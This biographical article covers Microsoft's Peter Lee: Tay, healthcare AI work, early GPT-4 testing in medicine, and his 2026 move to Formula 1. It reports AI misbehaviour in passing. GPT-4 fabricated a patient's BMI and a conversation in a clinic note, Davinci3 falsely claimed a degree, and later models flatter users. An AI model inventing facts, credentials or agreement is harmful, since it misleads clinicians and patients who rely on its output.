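Lee promised that Tay would return only when Microsoft was "confident we can better anticipate malicious intent", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Five days later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test. Tay posted messages about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, and Microsoft shut it down again.

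Lee's apology was frank by corporate standards, but the attack he said Microsoft had overlooked was predictable. Anyone who lets anonymous strangers on Twitter train a bot should expect some of them to train it to behave badly. The way NExT set goals may not have helped, because a team that has to show people will talk to its bot every day could meet that goal with a bot that says terrible things.

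### Advising Washington

Lee continued to work on research policy after he joined Microsoft. In 2012 he testified to the Senate commerce committee at a hearing called "Five Years of the America COMPETES Act", about a 2007 law that had authorised larger budgets for the National Science Foundation and other science agencies. According to Microsoft's list of his public service, that year he also chaired a National Research Council study of innovation in information technology, which dealt with the effect of federal research spending on economic growth. He co-chaired a review, for the president's science advisers, of the computing research programme he had discussed with the House in 2009. He still had an interest in research funding, though it was now less direct, because Microsoft hired universities' graduates and used their results.

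In 2016 President Obama appointed Lee to the twelve-member Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity. Its report, published that December, made 16 recommendations, divided into 53 actions. The commissioners wanted the government to train 100,000 new cybersecurity workers by 2020, appoint an ambassador for cybersecurity, and promote stronger ways of proving identity online, because so many breaches begin with a stolen password. They also proposed a security label for technology products, like the nutrition label on food. Obama had seven weeks left in office, so most of this was advice to his successor. The commissioners reported jointly, so we can't tell from the report which proposals were Lee's.

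### Head of Microsoft Research again

Shum left Microsoft in February 2020, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, took over his responsibilities. The company then made Eric Horvitz, who had been running the research laboratories, its first chief scientific officer. Lee replaced Horvitz as head of the laboratories and took charge of several incubation teams, while continuing to lead Microsoft Healthcare, GeekWire reported at the time. This put the laboratories and much of the product-focused work under one person again, five years after the split.

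Six years later, GeekWire gave September 2022 as the date when Lee "took the helm" of Microsoft Research, but it had announced his appointment in 2020, so the later date most likely marks a change of title. In 2020 he was a corporate vice-president, and a podcast listed in his Microsoft biography calls his organisation "Microsoft Research & Incubations". Later biographies, such as the Kaiser Permanente School of Medicine's, call him president of Microsoft Research. Both dates are right if he became president in September 2022, but no announcement from that month confirms that he did.

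He spent more and more of his time on medicine in these years, and he was among the people at Microsoft who tested GPT-4 before its release.

### Microsoft Science and Formula 1

Around March 2026, Lee handed leadership of Microsoft Research to Igor Tsyganskiy, who had been Microsoft's global chief information security officer since 2023 and kept that job. Lee became president of Microsoft Science, which covers the physical, biological and medical sciences. According to GeekWire, he wrote on LinkedIn that the post would "reduce my management responsibilities" and let him spend as much time as possible on technical work. He planned to begin with AI simulations of patients, populations and laboratories for use in biomedical research.

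He stayed in the post for about half a year before announcing that he would leave Microsoft. Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reported the news on 1 October. On 12 October he told Herrera, of *Fortune*, that he was going to the Mercedes Formula 1 team, in a newly created role as an adviser on AI. He expected a one-year contract with an option for a second year, and his exact title was still under discussion. He listed four aims:

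- to use AI on physics problems for the car
- to get departments to share their data and work together more
- to build financial and predictive models
- to advise the team on how the sport's regulators might govern AI

Lee had raced karts and small single-seaters when he was young, and he told Herrera, "I have always wanted to be a racer." He also thought racing was like medicine, since in both fields highly trained people have to make important decisions quickly with too little information.

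Lee was taking up a childhood ambition, so his move is weak evidence that AI is reshaping the job market, though Herrera treats it as further proof. Several other senior executives left Microsoft in 2026 as Nadella focused the company on business customers and the cloud. This may have made it easier for Lee to go, but neither he nor Microsoft has said so.

Mercedes did not immediately respond to Herrera's request for comment. A day later, *Microsoft's top science exec is leaving to fulfill a childhood dream* (Bishop, 2026) still described the job as a plan, and no one has publicly confirmed since then that Lee has started.

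## How did a compiler researcher come to lead work on AI in medicine?

Lee came to lead work on AI in medicine because Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked him to. Lee had no medical training and had never planned to work in health, and he said on a Microsoft podcast in March 2020 that the request had confused him. Microsoft already had contracts with almost 169,000 healthcare organisations, and he couldn't see why Nadella wanted a "research-y" group to work on health. He decided that Nadella was thinking about a future in which medicine would depend on AI, cloud computing and very large amounts of data.

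Nadella probably chose Lee for his experience turning research into products at NExT. Lee joked that "growth mindset", a favourite phrase of Nadella's, was a euphemism for the dread he felt each time his job changed. In Microsoft's *Unique opportunity for India to leap ahead with AI in healthcare*, he compared the start of the work to being "dropped in the middle of the Indian Ocean and asked to find land".

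### Healthcare NExT and Microsoft Healthcare

Microsoft announced Healthcare NExT on 16 February 2017. Lee described it to Fortune (2017) as an "internal incubator" for joint work with healthcare companies. The first partner was the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), which had more than 25 hospitals and 3,600 doctors. UPMC wanted to cut the time its doctors spent on electronic paperwork. Lee's team chose projects the same way the rest of NExT did, according to Xconomy's *Microsoft’s Strategy for Finding What’s Next in Healthcare A.I* (2017).

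The early projects had little in common beyond AI and the cloud. Neowin's *Microsoft and partners focus on transforming healthcare with use of cloud, AI* listed genome analysis, health chatbots and InnerEye, a tool for planning radiotherapy. Another project, EmpowerMD, drafted doctors' notes from their conversations with patients. With Adaptive Biotechnologies, Lee's researchers also tried to map which of the immune system's T-cells recognise which antigens, the molecules that set off an immune response. They used machine-learning models that Microsoft had first developed for translation.

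By 2019 Lee was running Microsoft Healthcare. He thought its most important problem, and its "least sexy", was getting computer systems to exchange medical data. After a career in programming languages, he was more familiar with this kind of problem than with diagnosis. He told the 2020 podcast that the share of American health records in digital form had risen from about 15% to over 98% in ten years, but that the data was in thousands of incompatible formats. Microsoft backed a common format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) and built it into its cloud. Josh Mandel, its chief architect for this work, also spent time persuading Google, Amazon and Salesforce to use FHIR.

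One group made a chatbot for finding clinical trials. A search for "breast cancer" on the US government's trial register returned hundreds of technical documents. The group used software to extract each trial's details from the register, and the chatbot then talked with the patient or doctor to find suitable trials.

Lee also said that tools for diagnosis and treatment were outside Microsoft Healthcare's purpose. He called them "incredibly important for the world" but said "they are not Microsoft businesses". Researchers who wanted to build them could work through AI for Health, the company's philanthropic programme.

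### InnerEye

InnerEye was a treatment tool of this kind. Before radiotherapy, a specialist marks the tumour and the healthy organs around it on a three-dimensional scan, so that the beam can hit the tumour and spare the organs. Doing this by hand, slice by slice, can take hours. Microsoft wanted to reduce that to minutes while leaving experts in full control of the result, according to *Healthcare NExT, czyli jak Microsoft chce przekształcić opiekę medyczną* on the Polish site CentrumXP.

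The software learned from scans that experts had outlined. Given a new scan, it labelled each small block of tissue as part of a particular structure or as background. These labels formed the outlines, which the specialist then corrected.

In 2020 Ozan Oktay, a Microsoft researcher, and colleagues published a test of the software in *JAMA Network Open*, using scans of people with prostate or head and neck cancer. The software's outlines differed from an expert's by about as much as experts' outlines differ from each other. Checking and correcting them took about five minutes or less per scan, compared with more than an hour to draw them by hand. The test did not measure whether patients did any better.

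Microsoft released the InnerEye software as open source that year instead of selling it as a medical product, which fits what Lee had said about the company's business. Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England, had started the project years earlier, and Lee's part was to run the programme that supported it. Addenbrooke's Hospital, also in Cambridge, had worked with Microsoft on the research. It used the software to build its own tool, OSAIRIS, and announced in 2023 that it was using OSAIRIS for patients.

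### Election to the National Academy of Medicine

The National Academy of Medicine (2019) announced Lee's election on 21 October 2019. It cited him for "advancing state-of-the-art artificial intelligence for precision medicine", meaning care fitted to the individual patient, and for work on cloud technology for healthcare. The citation mentions genomics, the immune system, medical imaging and the exchange of health data, which closely match Microsoft Healthcare's list of projects. The academy therefore honoured Lee mainly for research he led, much of which other people carried out.

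Current members of the National Academy of Medicine elect new ones, and that year they chose 90 regular and 10 international members. The academy's rules reserve at least a quarter of its places for people from outside the health professions, such as engineers and lawyers. Members agree to volunteer for the National Academies, which advise the US government and public. Lee called his election "sort of validation" of the years he had spent learning about healthcare.

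### Early access to GPT-4

In 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, let a few people try an unreleased model, then code-named Davinci3, to see what it might mean for certain fields. Both companies asked Lee to find out how the model and its successors might affect healthcare and medical research. According to *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (Lee, Goldberg and Kohane, 2023), he had access more than six months before the public release in March 2023, so by about September 2022.

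Lee at first doubted what Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told him about the model, he recalled in *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, a podcast series he began in 2025. He was then annoyed with colleagues who seemed to be falling for it, and worried that Microsoft was about to bet heavily on it. He changed his mind when he used it himself.

Lee tested the model in thousands of chat sessions. He gave it questions from the US medical licensing exam, asked it to summarise and discuss articles, and had it explain its answers in plain language. He also asked it, in fresh sessions, to look for mistakes in its earlier output. He soon felt he was "in way over" his head on the medicine and called Isaac Kohane, a paediatric endocrinologist who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School.

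A few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the head of a clinic wrote to tell Lee that the receptionist there was already using it to write notes to patients after their visits. Lee and Kohane knew that such models invent facts, and decided to write a book about what the technology could and couldn't do. Kohane feared that two academics would produce something unreadable, so he recruited Carey Goldberg, a medical journalist.

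Lee and colleagues wrote the book in secret before GPT-4's release. They argued that GPT-4 could greatly improve medicine, that people should start testing it as widely as possible, and that work to give everyone access should begin at once. The book opens with a fictional day in the life of a young hospital doctor who uses GPT-4 on her phone without her hospital's approval and double-checks its answers. She asks about a patient with myeloma, a blood cancer, but a nurse then gets trial results for melanoma, a skin cancer. No character notices the mismatch, and the book's editors presumably missed it too.

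### The clinic note with an invented number

Two weeks after GPT-4 came out, Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023) published a shorter account in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, titled *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*. They reported that the model answered more than 90% of licensing-exam questions correctly, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for medicine. Their examples, which they had run on an unreleased version in December 2022, were an exam question, a request for advice about a patient with lung disease, and a clinic note that GPT-4 wrote from a transcript.

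GPT-4 wrote the note from a transcript of a conversation between a clinician and Meg, a 20-year-old student who runs nine miles a day and thinks she is fat. The clinician reads out her blood pressure, pulse and height, but not her weight, and never names her illness. GPT-4's note correctly identified anorexia nervosa, recorded that Meg denied being ill, and listed the heart problems, the blood tests and the next steps in treatment.

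The note also gave her body-mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, as 14.8. GPT-4 had made the number up, because the transcript didn't give her weight. Lee and colleagues then pasted the transcript and the note into a new session and asked which facts weren't in the transcript. GPT-4 listed the BMI and two vaguer gaps. The clinician told it that Meg weighed 87 pounds, and it produced a revised note.

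Lee and colleagues presented this as a successful correction, but the revised note is still wrong. It gives Meg's weight and height (5 feet 5 inches, or 65 inches) and states that they result in a BMI of 14.8. In these units the formula is:

*BMI = 703 × weight / height² = 703 × 87 / 65² ≈ 14.5*

GPT-4 had kept its invented number and attached real measurements to it, which made the number look more reliable. Both versions of the note also describe a discussion with Meg and her mother about going into hospital, but in the transcript her mother hasn't yet come into the room and nobody mentions hospital. The revision also refers to "her anemia", which never comes up in the conversation. A false record of a conversation about hospital might change Meg's treatment, while the difference between 14.5 and 14.8 hardly would.

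The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released no longer made up the BMI when Lee and colleagues repeated the test. They warned that the model would keep changing and could get worse as well as better.

### Invented facts, human checking and regulation

Lee took the problem of AI inventing facts seriously from the start. In the book, he described asking Davinci3 how it knew so much about metformin, a diabetes drug. It replied that it had a master's degree in public health, and when he challenged this, it said it was "just messing around". He called such behaviour "downright alarming" in medicine. In the journal article, he and his coauthors explained that these errors are dangerous because they can be subtle and the model states them convincingly.

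He proposed that people check the output with help from a second AI session, an approach described in the book as "trust but verify". But the second session can miss errors, as it did in Meg's note, where it found one fabrication and missed another. A busy doctor who reads "GPT-4 has checked this" may well check less carefully.

People also invent things in medical notes. On a Microsoft podcast in 2025, Lee said that a human scribe at one of his own appointments had written down a reason for treatment that nobody had discussed, and that the insurer paid in full as a result. He suspected an AI scribe wouldn't have done this. Kohane agreed that this was true for now, but thought hospitals short of money would find ways to make AI do the same.

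Lee has mostly said what he doesn't want from regulation. While writing the book, the authors discussed licensing AI as governments license doctors, and he rejected the idea. He was still sceptical in 2025, arguing that a licensing exam works for people because examiners can assume a candidate cares about life and has common sense, which nobody can assume of a machine. This is a good argument, but it also weakens his own evidence from 2023, when his main number was an exam score. He admitted on the podcast that testing "hasn't gotten that much deeper" since. Goldberg said the authors "totally punted" on regulation.

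### A Microsoft executive assessing GPT-4

Lee was assessing a model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI, and Microsoft was building that model into its own products. Sébastien Bubeck also worked at Microsoft Research. Joseph Petro worked at Nuance, a Microsoft company that sold software for writing clinic notes, which were the article's first example.

Lee and colleagues addressed this in half a sentence near the end, writing that "we admit our bias as employees of the entities that created GPT-4". They also thanked Altman for his support, filed the journal's disclosure forms and published full transcripts in an appendix. The book includes a note that Microsoft, OpenAI and Harvard had no editorial control over it. It also has a foreword by Altman and a recommendation from Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder.

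The transcripts were the most useful of these measures because readers could find errors for themselves. But they couldn't show how often GPT-4 went wrong, since the authors had chosen the examples. Millenson (2023) pointed out in *Forbes* that the article called GPT-4's answers to doctors' questions generally useful "without giving detailed specifics". He contrasted it with a test at Stanford, where researchers gave 64 clinical scenarios to GPT-4, and concluded that doctors shouldn't rely on it for such advice yet.

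The journal ran the article in a series on AI in medicine. Kohane was a guest editor of the series, and he and Lee were writing their book at the time. Kohane may not have handled the article, but an outside editor would have been a better safeguard.

Lee's manner has probably helped him with sceptics. In his blog post *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* (2025), the patient advocate Dave deBronkart, known as e-Patient Dave, calls him "no promotional huckster" and the most reflective speaker at a conference on AI. DeBronkart was about to be a guest on Lee's podcast, so he wasn't a neutral judge. In 2025 Lee also admitted to quite a few errors, which is better evidence of his candour.

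### What he changed his mind about, and what the trials found

In 2023 Lee expected healthcare without GPT-4 to "quickly come to feel substandard". Two years later he and his coauthors went back over their predictions in two episodes of the podcast. He said that he had been wrong, or had missed something, on several points:

- **Paying for AI notes.** He had argued inside Microsoft against making a product that writes clinic notes, partly because he thought hospitals wouldn't pay for something that brought in no revenue. They did pay, and he said he had "been proven wrong".
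- **Flattery.** Davinci3 argued with its users. It objected when he asked it to impersonate Kohane for Kohane's mother, though it then played along. He didn't foresee that later models would agree with people too readily.
- **Invented facts.** When he first saw retrieval, in which software looks up relevant records and gives them to the model, he thought it would solve the problem. It turned out "a lot harder". He said that basic models had become much more accurate but that the newer reasoning models of the time invented more than they did.
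- **Bias.** He felt the book had "underplayed" the danger that AI would treat some groups of patients worse than others.
- **Catching mistakes.** The authors had predicted that AI would act as a second pair of eyes, for example on drug doses, and he had expected to see much more of this by 2025.

The book was right that AI would be used for paperwork first. Kohane said he had never seen doctors take up a technology faster than AI that listens to an appointment and drafts the note. But he also said trials had found that it saved no time. He suspected that doctors in a trial check each note unusually carefully because they know someone is watching. Goldberg had watched a doctor test two of these systems on a very talkative patient and found it hard to believe they saved no time. Both could be right. But if Kohane is, doctors in ordinary use save some of that time by checking the notes less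 carefully, and the authors had relied on doctors to check them.

Chris Longhurst of the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled study of AI-drafted replies to patients' emails. The drafts were longer and friendlier than doctors' own replies, but doctors spent about as much time reviewing them as they saved on writing, which puzzled Lee and Goldberg. Patients still benefit from a friendlier reply, so time saved may be the wrong measure.

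The most awkward result for the 2023 predictions came from a test of diagnosis that Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, described on the podcast. Doctors alone got about 75% of cases right, doctors using ChatGPT about 80%, and ChatGPT alone about 90%, so the doctors using it would have done better by accepting its answers. This fell short of the book's promise that people and AI together would achieve what neither could alone. Bubeck blamed the need to type in questions and thought AI should run in the background and send doctors notifications. Lee stressed that this was one test on written cases. A doctor with a real patient also has to decide what to ask and examine.

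In the Microsoft podcast's final episode, Lee said the authors had been "maybe even fixated" on the individual doctor, nurse or patient and had given little thought to the team or the health system. He had seen a similar problem in software development at Microsoft, where individual programmers produced 20% to 30% more with AI but a team of 25 did not, unless it also changed how it worked. Goldberg added that she knew of no sign yet that AI was shortening patients' treatment.

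In the same episode, Lee discussed a diagnostic system Microsoft had announced that summer, in which several AI agents consult and criticise one another. He credited it to Mustafa Suleyman's separate Microsoft AI group, and there is no evidence that he worked on it.

By 2026 he was talking more about reorganising healthcare. In Lifers with Christina Farr's *President of Microsoft Science saw ChatGPT coming* (2026), he discussed how AI could remove layers of administrative coordination and turn specialists into generalists. That October, as he prepared to leave Microsoft, he told Herrera that the question in both medicine and motor racing was how to add AI so that it helps people without distracting them, which is close to the problem Bubeck had described.

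### The Time list and the medical boards

Lee was on the board of Kaiser Permanente School of Medicine by 2020, when the host of the 2020 podcast introduced him as a member. He has also served on the boards of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the Brotman Baty Institute for Precision Medicine. In 2024, *Time* magazine named him one of the 100 most influential people in health.

Repertoire (2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, elected Lee to its board of trustees in May 2025. Kaiser Permanente was a Microsoft customer, and Microsoft worked with the Mayo Clinic to improve its AI products, so until Lee left Microsoft, he was helping to oversee institutions that did business with his employer.
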